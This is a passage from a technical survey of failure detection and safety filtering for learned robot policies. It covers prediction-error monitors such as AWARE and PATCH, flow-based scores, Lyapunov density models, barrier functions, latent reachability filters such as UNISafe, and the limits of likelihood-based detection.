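A large prediction error can also come from the sensors. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) measured this on 240 runs of a robotic crane with human operators. In 40 runs something struck the load or its cable, and in 120 the team slowed one of the motors. They recorded every run twice, once with precise motion tracking and once with only ordinary cameras.

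The measure of accuracy was average precision, which doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Random scores reached 0.17. Three detectors that used only prediction error did well with precise tracking, but with cameras their average precision fell by an average of 44 percent, and in one case from 0.84 to 0.41.

AWARE, the team's own system, fell from 0.93 to 0.77. It divides the error by the predicted spread, so that errors count for less where the model's predictions are more uncertain. This scaled error still deteriorated sharply with the cameras, but AWARE held up better because it has a second signal. A network estimates hidden properties, such as motor strength, from the crane's recent movements, and the monitor checks whether the estimate has drifted from its normal value. This second signal mostly caught mild motor faults, while the error was much better at detecting collisions.

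AWARE learned these estimates from simulated cranes with randomly varied motors and loads. Its normal values hold only for fixed operating conditions, so a harmless change in conditions could set off the alarm.

### Counting only errors in the robot's path

A single prediction error for the whole image gives a bag on the far side of the table the same weight as a box in front of the gripper. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the planned action chunk both to predict the scene and to determine which errors matter.

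PATCH divides the image from an overhead camera into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and encodes each as a vector. A dynamics model predicts the current vectors from earlier ones, the wrist camera, the joint readings and the actions. Each prediction has a mean and a standard deviation, and the patch's error e is the negative log-likelihood of the actual vector under that prediction, averaged over the numbers in the vector. A function ψ rescales this error to between 0 and 1, with 0 for errors within the range seen in training.

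The monitor then computes where the planned actions will take the gripper, projects that path into the image and widens it into a corridor. It also estimates how far the robot's own motion explains the change in each patch, as a number S between 0 and 1. If the corridor P contains |P| patches, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \psi(e_{ij})\,(1 - S_{ij}).$$

If the corridor covers 20 patches and a box fills five of them, with ψ = 1 and S = 0 there, the score is 0.25. The same box outside the corridor scores 0. The alarm also requires the evidence to last several frames.

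Any detector based on prediction error has trouble with a lasting obstacle. Once a box has stood still for a few frames, a model that relies on recent images predicts that it will stay there, and the error disappears. PATCH prevents this by storing the predicted vector in memory instead of the observed one wherever a patch shows an unexplained change, so its later predictions never include the box.

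The team tested PATCH on 400 short recordings of two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm. An alarm was correct only for the lasting obstruction.

| Version | Clean run | Clutter outside the path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in patches only | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
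| With the corridor | 5% | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| With the corridor and dynamics model | 5% | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| Full PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

The dynamics model made the largest difference, cutting alarms for brief obstructions from 91 to 31 percent. The filter for the robot's own motion and the requirement that evidence persist removed most of the remaining alarms.

These categories closely match PATCH's design, which favors it over monitors built for other purposes. The label for brief obstructions is also debatable, because they include a hand entering and leaving the work area, and many operators would want the robot to stop for that.

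In live tests, PATCH correctly signaled 18 of 20 disturbances, and the robot finished the task in 17 of the 20 runs. A monitor modeled on Römer and colleagues' detector signaled 16, but only 6 runs succeeded, mostly because it could not detect when the obstruction was gone. A localized error helps with this because it falls when someone clears the path.

PATCH detects obstructions and disturbed objects, but the study did not test whether it also detects the policy's own mistakes. The underlying policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of undisturbed runs. PATCH also needs a fixed, calibrated camera, because without one the corridor would fall on the wrong patches.

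### Scoring the outcome with a flow

Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor is both a latent dynamics model and a conditional flow. Given four past latent states and the four robot actions that follow them, it uses flow matching to learn the distribution of the latent state at the end of those actions. The monitor then runs the flow backward from the observed latent state to noise and uses the squared distance from the center of the noise distribution as the score, much as logpZO does for single observations.

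A small example shows how this differs from plain error. Suppose two numbers describe the scene after a grasp. In successful runs, the drape of the tissue has a standard deviation of 1, and the needle's position in the gripper has a standard deviation of 0.05. The model predicts 0 for both. In run A, the tissue is off by 1 and the needle matches the prediction. In run B, the tissue matches the prediction and the needle is off by 0.3.

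| | Squared error | Predictive spread | Squared distance in the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: tissue off by 1 | 1.00 | same for both | 1 |
| Run B: needle off by 0.3 | 0.09 | same for both | 36 |

The raw prediction error is higher for the harmless run. The spread of the predictions can't distinguish the two runs, because the monitor computes it without using the observed outcome. The flow rescales each deviation by how much that quantity normally varies, so the displaced needle stands out.

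The score can still miss an abnormal outcome that lies between two normal ones. If a flap of tissue always falls to −1 or +1, equally often, a one-dimensional flow has to map the center of the noise to the gap between them, so a flap stuck upright at 0 would get the lowest possible score. The full log density would be low there because it includes the volume correction, which this score leaves out.

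Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on 320 failed and 80 successful runs. Two tasks were simulated, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt, used a real surgical robot and synthetic tissue. The failures covered 20 types, from a dropped needle to a frozen camera. The team caused 230 of them deliberately, and 90 were the policy's own. They then calculated the other scores from the same world model, with these results for the wrist camera:

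| Score | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flow score | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Flow score, model without actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Predictive spread | 4.1% | 0% |

The gap remained when the team chose thresholds afterward to allow 5 percent false alarms on each task, so strict thresholds don't explain it. The error then caught 29.1 percent of failures, the spread 6.9 percent, and the flow score 96.9 percent. The error worked well on one task, tissue retraction, where it caught 33 of 40 failures but gave false alarms on 4 of 20 successful runs. On the other three tasks together, it caught 30 of 280 failures.

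The spread performed poorly in Huang and colleagues' study but was the best of Ward and colleagues' scores. The two studies measured it differently. Ward and colleagues' network outputs its standard deviations directly. Huang and colleagues drew 16 possible outcomes from their flow and measured how much these varied, which mainly reflects the variety of normal outcomes. A needle slip in an otherwise familiar scene doesn't change that variety, and the spread detected none of the 20 needle slips, while the flow score detected all of them. Huang and colleagues' test set was also much larger, so their result is the stronger evidence that spread alone is unreliable, at least when computed from samples.

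Giving the model the actions matters most when the images look normal but don't fit the commands. When the camera freezes, every frame looks ordinary, but the scene should have moved. The full model caught 9 of these 10 failures, and the version without actions caught 2. When the team made the instrument respond wrongly to its commands, the full model caught all 20 failures, and the version without actions caught 11.

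The monitor caught 227 of 230 deliberate failures and 79 of 90 of the policy's own failures, which are closer to what a hospital would face. Results also varied across training runs. Over four runs, the wrist-camera detector caught an average of 93.4 percent of failures, with 4.7 percent false alarms.

The score is conditional on the recent past, so it has a weakness similar to RC-NF's. If the recent past is already abnormal, the latest state may look normal given what came before. Huang and colleagues suggest this contributed to the fixed camera's poor results on unfamiliar starting positions. Adding an alarm based on single observations raised the fixed camera's detection rate from 46.2 to 64.1 percent, with no false alarms.

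*MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a flow-matching world model trained on normal runs, which predicts contact forces as well as images. The flow only generates forecasts. The anomaly score comes from a second network trained on frame-by-frame anomaly labels, so the method still needs labeled failures. Its dataset has 1,817 recordings with anomalies across 18 tasks.

Ward and colleagues' model, AWARE and PATCH all predict bell curves and contain no flow.

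### When the model barely reacts to the action

To reject a command before sending it, a monitor has to judge the state the model predicts, because there is no observation yet from which to compute prediction error. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when the model's predictions change too little in response to changes in the command. The model then predicts nearly the same state for an untried command as for a familiar one, so the unfamiliarity score stays low while the true error grows.

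The main example is a simulated car that moves past an obstacle at constant speed and controls only its steering. The training data contain no collisions. They include many images from near the obstacle, but almost every steering command recorded there turns the car safely away. The model therefore has little evidence of what other commands would do, and it learns that steering has hardly any effect near the obstacle, where it matters most. The same gap in the data lets larger world models predict success whatever the action.

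Yu and colleagues also prove when such a miss must happen. Let d be the distance between a new command and a familiar one. Suppose the true next state changes by at least m·d, while the predicted one changes by at most L·d, with L smaller than m. Let ε₀ be the model's error for the familiar command, γ the margin by which that command's score lies below the threshold, and K the most the score can change per unit of change in the predicted state. Then, for commands close enough that these bounds hold,

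$$\text{true error} \ge (m - L)\,d - \varepsilon_0, \qquad \text{score} \le \text{threshold} - \gamma + K L\, d.$$

Suppose m = 1, K = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.05. If the model is nearly unresponsive, with L = 0.1, the score cannot cross the threshold until d exceeds 1, and by then the true error is at least 0.85. If L is 0.8, the score may cross the threshold once d exceeds 0.125.

The proposed remedy changes how the model trains. If F is the predicted next latent state and u the command, the training adds the penalty

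$$\max\left(0,\; g - \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial u} \right\rVert^2\right),$$

which is positive whenever the prediction's sensitivity to the command falls below a target g. The penalty applies only to the part of the data where examples are dense, because forcing strong reactions where data are sparse could make the predictions worse.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a filter that checks randomly chosen commands and replaces those whose score is too high. They used three unfamiliarity scores: the distance to the nearest familiar predictions, a flow-matching score, and the disagreement among ten networks. The table gives the share of collision-free runs over 200 runs of the simulated car and 50 of a real four-legged robot.

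| Score | Car, ordinary model | Car, with penalty | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped in every case, but the choice of score mattered more in most comparisons. The flow score beat the other two even when it used the ordinary model and they used the improved one. The flow is conditioned on the state and the command, so it can react to an odd command even if the predicted state doesn't change.

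The ensemble did worst with the car, partly because all ten networks were trained to imitate the same dynamics model. If that model doesn't account for the steering, all ten can make the same wrong prediction. On the real robot, the ensemble's filter predicted further ahead than the other two, which makes the comparison less direct.

The penalty makes the model react more strongly, but not necessarily in the right way. In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack, the penalty with a target of 8 lowered the failure rate from 11.8 to 4.7 percent. With a target of 12, the failure rate was 12.8 percent, slightly worse than with no penalty.

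## Steering away from unfamiliar states instead of only flagging them

An alarm can prevent a failure only if the robot can still act to avoid it. If a stack of blocks has already begun to topple, correctly flagging the scene won't keep the blocks from falling. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, add that detecting an unfamiliar state doesn't tell the robot how to get out of it. They and several other groups therefore compute whether a safe action remains and have the robot take it in time. Control engineers call a program that does this a safety filter. It checks each action the policy proposes, lets most through, and replaces those that would lead to an unsafe state.

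### The worst point on the best path

A density model such as a normalizing flow can serve as a crude safety filter by forbidding any action whose density is too low. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this filter can fail, because an action that is common in the training data can still lead to a state where every further action is rare.

Their alternative scores an action by the least familiar moment the robot will meet if it chooses its later actions as well as possible:

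$$G(s_0, a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \ldots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; \big[-\log P(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

P is the density of a state and action in the training data. The maximum selects the least familiar moment on a given path, and the minimum selects the path on which that moment is least unfamiliar. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove that a system can stay close to a resting point.

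Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, and the filter forbids negative log densities above 3 (densities below about 0.05). The first action has a density of 0.30, or 1.2 as a negative log, but everything the robot could do afterward has a density of 0.001, or 6.9. The second action has a density of 0.10, or 2.3, and the robot can continue from there indefinitely without the density falling below 0.10. A plain density limit allows both actions and ranks the first as more familiar. The Lyapunov density model gives the first action a score of 6.9, the larger of its two values, so the filter rejects it one step before the density drops. The second action scores 2.3 and passes.

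Applying the plain density limit to a longer plan doesn't solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which the dead end lies just beyond it, and the planner enters the dead end even when given the exact density and dynamics.

No computer can search through all possible futures, so a network learns G from recorded transitions by repeating the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s', a')\Big\},$$

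where s′ is the state that follows. This closely resembles Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, which adds the reward of an action to the value of the best next action. Here a maximum replaces the sum, so one very unfamiliar moment determines the score of the whole path.

If G is exact, a robot that starts below the limit can always find a next action that keeps it there. A learned G is only approximate. Training also often discounts the future slightly, which weakens the guarantee even if there are no other errors. With a limit of 3 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the upper bound that Kang and colleagues prove for the negative log density rises to 3/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 8.2, after 100 steps.

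The team used a Lyapunov density model to constrain a planner on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopping robot to a target, landing a spacecraft, and controlling a patient's blood sugar. With each method at its best threshold, the planner did better with this model than with a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement among several dynamics models, or no constraint. The threshold mattered a great deal. The hopper fell over when the threshold was loose and reached the target when it was moderate. When it was very strict, the hopper stood still, which kept it in familiar states but didn't get it to the target.

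### Barriers learned from demonstrations

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses camera images, unlike the work by Kang and colleagues, and filters actions in the latent space of a learned dynamics model. The filter uses a barrier function B, which is positive where the robot should stay, zero at the edge of that region and negative outside it. It limits how fast B may fall, and the limit tightens as B approaches zero. In a simple version, B may fall no faster than its current value per second, so the robot can move almost freely at B = 2, but at B = 0.2 the limit is only 0.2 per second. Among the actions that respect the limit, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

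Castañeda and colleagues had only safe demonstrations, so they had to generate examples of states outside the region. At a demonstrated state, they picked actions the demonstrator would have been unlikely to choose and used the dynamics model to predict the state each would lead to one step later. They then trained B to be negative at those predicted states and positive at the demonstrated ones.

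They tested the filter on two simulated tasks with controllers that ignored obstacles. One controller moved a robot straight toward a goal in a room with a block in the middle, and the other drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with corners. The filter reduced the share of time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7 to 0.3 percent, and the share of time the car spent in collision from 81 to 1.6 percent. A second filter, which blocked actions with a low density in the current state, reduced these shares to 2.5 and 8.8 percent at its strictest setting. It also changed the commands about 1.7 and 2.7 times as much as the first filter, although it received the exact state instead of images. The comparison supports Kang and colleagues' argument that a filter has to consider where an action leads, but it covers only 20 short runs of each task.

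Castañeda and colleagues state that their barrier function lacks the usual proof that the robot will stay inside the region, because training enforces the conditions only at sampled points. Their method also assumes that no demonstration passes through a state from which failure is already unavoidable.

### Failures the robot can no longer avoid

A filter that learns only from safe data has to treat everything unfamiliar as off limits. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define failure directly instead. In their main experiment, they labeled the images in recorded runs that show a failure, such as candy spilled on a table. A classifier ℓ learns to give a positive number to latent states without a failure and a negative number to those with one. Their latent safety filter then uses a world model to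 compute whether the robot can still avoid failing:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. V is the lowest classifier score the robot will meet if it always takes the safest available action. The equation has the same structure as the Lyapunov density model, with the signs reversed and the classifier in place of the density. A negative V means that the robot has passed the point of no return, after which no action can still prevent the failure.

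Reinforcement learning produces V together with a fallback policy, which chooses the action that leads to the highest V. This training happens entirely inside the world model, so it causes no further accidents. But it requires some recorded failures, because the world model has to learn what failures look like and what leads to them.

While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that the policy's next action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback policy's action. The margin could in theory be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors.

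In one simulated task, an arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. It may push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. In an example run where they fell, the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the blocks were lying down. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The 14 steps of extra warning would not have prevented the fall, since a negative V means the blocks will fall whatever the robot does. A filter has to intervene while V is still positive, which is another reason for the margin.

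Across 50 runs of this task, the filter reduced how often a red block fell, from 36 to 20 percent of runs, and the success rate rose from 64 to 80 percent. With a rival filter that estimated the probability of failure, a red block fell in 28 percent of runs. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22 percent, but the robot then failed to finish 70 percent of its runs.

The team also tested the filter on a real arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the robot moved at random, and in 150 it spilled candy. The researchers trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag so that it would lift the open bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which dropped one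 Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colors and on a table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the bags as similar, but the dynamics model, trained on one soft bag, made wrong predictions for the stiffer ones. The filter cannot detect this because it never checks whether the model's predictions are reliable.

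V is also limited to the kind of failure it was trained on. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user define the failure while the robot is in use by supplying an image of the unwanted outcome, such as objects in a part of the table that should stay clear. The filter then keeps the robot away from latent states that resemble the image. A conformal threshold sets how close a resemblance counts as failure, but its guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not errors in V.

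### When the model predicts an escape that doesn't exist

Seo and colleagues demonstrate this failure with a Dubins car, a simple simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid two hazards, but the world model's training data never show it inside one of them. When the planned steering takes the car into that hazard, the predicted images show it jumping to a safe spot elsewhere, so V rates driving into the hazard as safe. The fallback policy makes the problem worse because it selects actions with the highest V, which can be ones whose safety the model has overestimated.

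Seo and colleagues' own filter, UNISafe, scores transitions instead of predicted states. Checking whether the predicted state is familiar would miss the problem, because the car's new position looks ordinary even though the model had no data for the combination of state and action that led to it.

It trains an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network f_k outputs a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. Where data are plentiful the networks agree, and where data are missing they tend to differ. UNISafe measures this disagreement by the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

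$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k).$$

H is the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of the networks' pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of their individual predictions. Subtracting the second removes the randomness that every network predicts, which leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

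In the simplest case, two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance Δ apart. The divergence is then

$$u = -\ln\frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}.$$

If both networks predict that a ball will roll 10 cm with the same standard deviation σ, u is zero however large σ is. If their predictions are 3 cm apart and σ is 1 cm, u is 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If σ is 3 cm, u is only 0.12 for the same gap, because deviations of that size are likely under each network's prediction.

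### Setting the limit on uncertainty

UNISafe sets ε, its threshold for u, with a version of the conformal rule. The basic rule keeps the highest score from each held-out run, but Seo and colleagues found that a few noisy scores could then set the threshold so high that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions. They instead use a high percentile of the scores within each run. For their tests with a real Jenga tower, they took the 90th percentile from each of 30 runs and set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 numbers.

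The resulting guarantee is weaker than one for whole runs. With at least 90 percent probability, no more than a tenth of the transitions in a new run like the 30 runs will be above the threshold. In a run of 200 steps, the filter could therefore intervene unnecessarily 20 times and still meet the guarantee.

Detection accuracy depends on the threshold ε. In a test where the car's data contained no failures, the calibrated ε distinguished safe states from those where failure was unavoidable with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 0.71, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced it to 0.90.

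### Counting uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe adds u to the latent state and replaces the classifier's score with

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where κ is a positive constant. Suppose the classifier gives a predicted state a comfortable 0.8, but u is 0.7, ε is 0.5 and κ is 1. The second term is then −0.2, so the transition counts as a failure. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the plain latent safety filter. V now turns negative when every available path leads either to a labeled failure or to predictions that the model can't support, and the fallback policy learns to avoid both.

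During a run, the robot executes the policy's action if u is below the threshold and V at the predicted next state is above the margin. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, unless its own action is also too uncertain, in which case the robot halts. Seo and colleagues recommend that it then ask a person for help. In a demonstration with the Jenga tower, changing the color of the target block did not make the robot halt, but much larger changes to the scene did.

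UNISafe's gain over the plain filter depends on how well the data cover dangerous states. Seo and colleagues tested this with the car and a round obstacle. Their data combined 1,000 expert runs that avoided the obstacle with a varying number of random runs, some of which hit it. The table shows each filter's balanced accuracy.

| Random runs in the training data | Plain latent safety filter | UNISafe |
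|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random runs, measuring uncertainty made no difference. That many runs are easy to collect with a simulated car, but expensive with a robot that can break things.

### Pulling a block from a stack

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained UNISafe's world model on 3,000 runs, including failures, then tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

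| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut the failure rate from 41 to 20 percent. The success rate rose by 14 percentage points and the timeout rate by 7. UNISafe also overrode more than a third of the policy's actions, which would be a lot if a person were steering the robot.

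The version in the last row measures how much the networks' mean predictions vary and does not separate randomness from lack of data. It failed least often, but only because it left more than a quarter of runs unfinished. The failure rate means little without the share of unfinished runs, because a filter that never let the robot move would fail even less often. A version that used a flow density instead of disagreement failed in 24 percent of runs.

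The filter that learned only from successes treats every failure as unfamiliar, which is the assumption behind FAIL-Detect and the barrier functions. It failed more often than UNISafe, but it succeeded almost as often, intervened much less, and had only half as many training runs. On this task, then, labeled failures and a measure of uncertainty reduced accidents but barely increased successes.

In these runs, the filters checked the same policy that had produced their training data. Seo and colleagues also tried a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations, and a harder version of the task in which the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The table gives the share of failed runs, with the share of unfinished runs in parentheses.

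| Policy and task | No filter | Plain latent safety filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, standard blocks | 41% (1%) | 30% (1%) | 20% (8%) |
| Original policy, varied blocks | 52% (0%) | 49% (0%) | 22% (14%) |
| Diffusion policy, standard blocks | 44% (4%) | 51% (7%) | 15% (28%) |
| Diffusion policy, varied blocks | 58% (25%) | 62% (20%) | 31% (31%) |

The diffusion policy failed more often with the plain filter than with no filter. A fallback action based on a wrong prediction can evidently be worse than the action it replaces. A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't have this risk. UNISafe reduced failures in every setting, but with the diffusion policy it left about three in ten tasks unfinished.

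Penalizing uncertainty while training the policy did not remove the need for a filter. A policy that Seo and colleagues trained this way failed in 63 percent of runs with standard blocks and 95 percent with varied ones. Adding the UNISafe filter to that policy reduced the failure rates to 26 and 36 percent.

### Jenga

UNISafe was tested on a real robot arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top without toppling the tower. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 in which the tower collapsed, and 150 random runs without contact. The team then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the plain latent safety filter, even though the team had raised the plain filter's margin to make it more cautious.

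The difference is large, but the replayed commands don't react to what the filter does, and every sequence is one that should be stopped. The test therefore can't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good run or how many tasks it would let the robot complete. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could tilt and pull blocks carefully, and the filter intervened when the movements became erratic. All the trials used nearly the same arrangement of blocks. Seo and colleagues say that the filter can't protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement, although it can flag one as unfamiliar.

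UNISafe doesn't guarantee safety. Its conformal guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not errors in the value function V or the fallback policy, both of which come from approximate reinforcement learning. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and faces no outside disturbances. The world model can also mispredict familiar transitions, and the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues likewise report no formal assurance for the plain filter, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can add up in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

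### Steering back toward the demonstrations

A safety filter replaces the policy's action with another, whereas *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) adjusts the action while the policy is still generating it. The system measures the squared distance from the current latent state to the nearest one in the expert demonstrations. While this distance is below a threshold, the policy acts as usual.

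Above the threshold, the system intervenes in the last denoising steps of the diffusion policy, for example the final 10 of 100. At each of these steps, a latent dynamics model predicts the state that the nearly finished action sequence would lead to. The system then shifts the actions in the direction that brings this state closer to the demonstrations. It leaves the earlier steps alone because the actions are still mostly noise then, which would make the model's predictions unreliable.

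To help steer the robot back to familiar states, the dynamics model needs data from outside the demonstrations. Sun and Song collect these data by running half-trained copies of the policy, which make many mistakes. Nobody has to label or correct these runs. The policy itself learns only from the expert demonstrations, so it doesn't learn from the mistakes.

Latent Policy Barrier was tested on five simulated benchmarks. The policy learned from only a fifth of the usual demonstrations on all of them except LIBERO-10. The table compares success rates for the policy alone, a policy retrained with its own successful runs added to the data, and Latent Policy Barrier.

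| Task | Policy alone | Retrained on its own successes | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Toolhang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| LIBERO-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The steering method improved performance on every task by 9 to 17 percentage points. Retraining matched it on Square and came within 4 to 6 points on three other tasks. However, retraining requires someone to sort the successful runs from the failed ones, whereas the steering method works on a finished policy.

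Latent Policy Barrier starts steering only when the current state is already unfamiliar, and it evaluates only the predicted state at the end of the planned actions. It doesn't compute whether the robot can stay near the demonstrations after that, so Kang and colleagues' objection to plain density limits also applies to it. This matters little for a gripper that has drifted off course and can move back, but it would matter for a block that has begun to tip.

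*Interactive Diffusion Policy* applies Latent Policy Barrier to a robot arm that shares its workspace with people. When proximity sensors on the arm detect an approaching person or object, a conventional controller moves the arm out of the way. This movement takes the arm into positions that no demonstration contains, where the learned policy often can't resume its task, so Latent Policy Barrier guides the arm back to familiar states. A filter that forbade unfamiliar states might have blocked the evasive movement.

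The experiment compared three versions on a pick-and-place task, with 80 trials each, starting from positions where an evasive movement might leave the arm. Without guidance, the robot completed the task in 25.0 percent of trials. With a dynamics model trained on runs of half-trained policies, as Sun and Song had done, it completed 63.8 percent. Training the model instead on recordings of real evasive movements, in which a person guided the arm back whenever the policy got stuck, raised this to 91.3 percent. These figures measure only how well the robot resumes its work. The evidence that it avoids obstacles while doing the task comes from a few example runs, and it has not yet been tested with several people in the workspace.

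## Does a low likelihood mean an unfamiliar state?

A flow-based monitor works only if the flow assigns a lower density to unfamiliar states than to familiar ones. Training raises the density of the demonstrations, and because the total probability must stay at 1, the density has to fall somewhere else. But the training data contain no unfamiliar states, so nothing ensures that it falls in the states where a robot might fail.

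### When unfamiliar images score higher

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a flow can give higher likelihoods to images from a different set than to images like those it was trained on. In the best-known case, a flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson suggested in 2020 that this happens because image flows mostly learn how neighboring pixels relate to one another, and much less about what the image shows. Ward and colleagues cite both papers when describing known weaknesses of density models.

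Neighboring pixels have similar colors in nearly every photograph, so a smooth image fits this local pattern well whatever it shows. If a cloth covered a robot's camera, a flow over raw pixels might therefore give the blank view a high density, even though no demonstration contains anything like it.

Designers of robot detectors have mostly avoided this problem by fitting the flow to features instead of pixels. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) say in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* that they did so because flows can give unfamiliar images high likelihoods. Their flow is fitted to the raw class scores that an object detector computes for each object it finds. FAIL-Detect's flow works on encoder features, and RC-NF's on the positions of tracked points.

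When a density is computed on features, its ranking of states depends on the encoder, even if the density is exact. Suppose state A has a density of 0.5 and state B has a density of 0.1, so B looks less familiar. An encoder that stretches the region around A tenfold and leaves the region around B alone lowers A's density to 0.05. A now looks less familiar than B, although neither state has become more or less common. Feng and colleagues add that compact features tend to improve detection, while collapsed features, which make different inputs look alike, harm it.

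### Most probable but not typical

A simple example shows that a perfectly trained model can have the same problem. Suppose a state consists of 100 independent numbers, which in the training data all follow the standard bell curve, and the model has learned this density exactly. The log density of a state z is then

$$\log p(z) = -91.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2,$$

where ‖z‖² is the squared length, the sum of the 100 squared numbers. It averages 100 in the training data, which gives an average log density of −141.9. Now suppose the model receives states from a different source, whose numbers vary only half as much. Their squared length averages 25, and their average log density is −104.4. These states are unfamiliar, but they get a much higher density than the training data, so a monitor that looks for low densities would never flag them.

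In d dimensions, the squared length of standard Gaussian noise has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). For d = 100, the standard deviation is about 14, so nearly all samples have squared lengths between 60 and 140. The density is highest at the center, where it is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a point with squared length 100. Yet fewer than one sample in 100,000 has a squared length below 50, because there is so little volume near the center.

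Samples usually fall in a region called the typical set. A typicality test raises an alarm if a state's density is too far above or below its usual value. The test would easily catch the states from the other source, whose squared length of 25 is more than five standard deviations below the mean. Feng and colleagues list such tests among the refinements that have given encouraging results on raw images.

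A typicality test can also miss unusual states. A state with one number at 10 and the other 99 at zero has a squared length of 100, which is typical, even though that one number is ten standard deviations from its mean.

### What logpZO measures

These points bear on logpZO, the score that did best in FAIL-Detect's tests. It drops the flow's volume correction and uses only the squared length of the noise vector that an observation maps to. In Xu and colleagues' main description, the flow carries the observation all the way to the noise. If the flow were exact, familiar observations would have squared lengths of about 274 ± 23 in their simplest simulated task and about 6,732 ± 116 in the harder real one.

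An observation at the center would then be extremely atypical but get the lowest possible anomaly score. Xu and colleagues set a lower limit on their alarm band, equal to the lowest score in the calibration runs. But their alarm rule checks only the upper limit, because they treat only high scores as signs of failure.

A sum over thousands of numbers also dilutes a fault that affects only a few of them. The towel-folding observations contain 4,176 numbers, so the squared length of the noise vector would have a standard deviation of about 91 across ordinary observations. To push an otherwise average observation into the top 5 percent of that range, a single number in its noise vector would have to be about 12 standard deviations from its mean.

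The team's step-by-step description, however, replaces the full path with a single step, and this changes what the score measures. At the start of the path, the network can only output the average direction from the observation O to the noise Z. The noise averages zero, so

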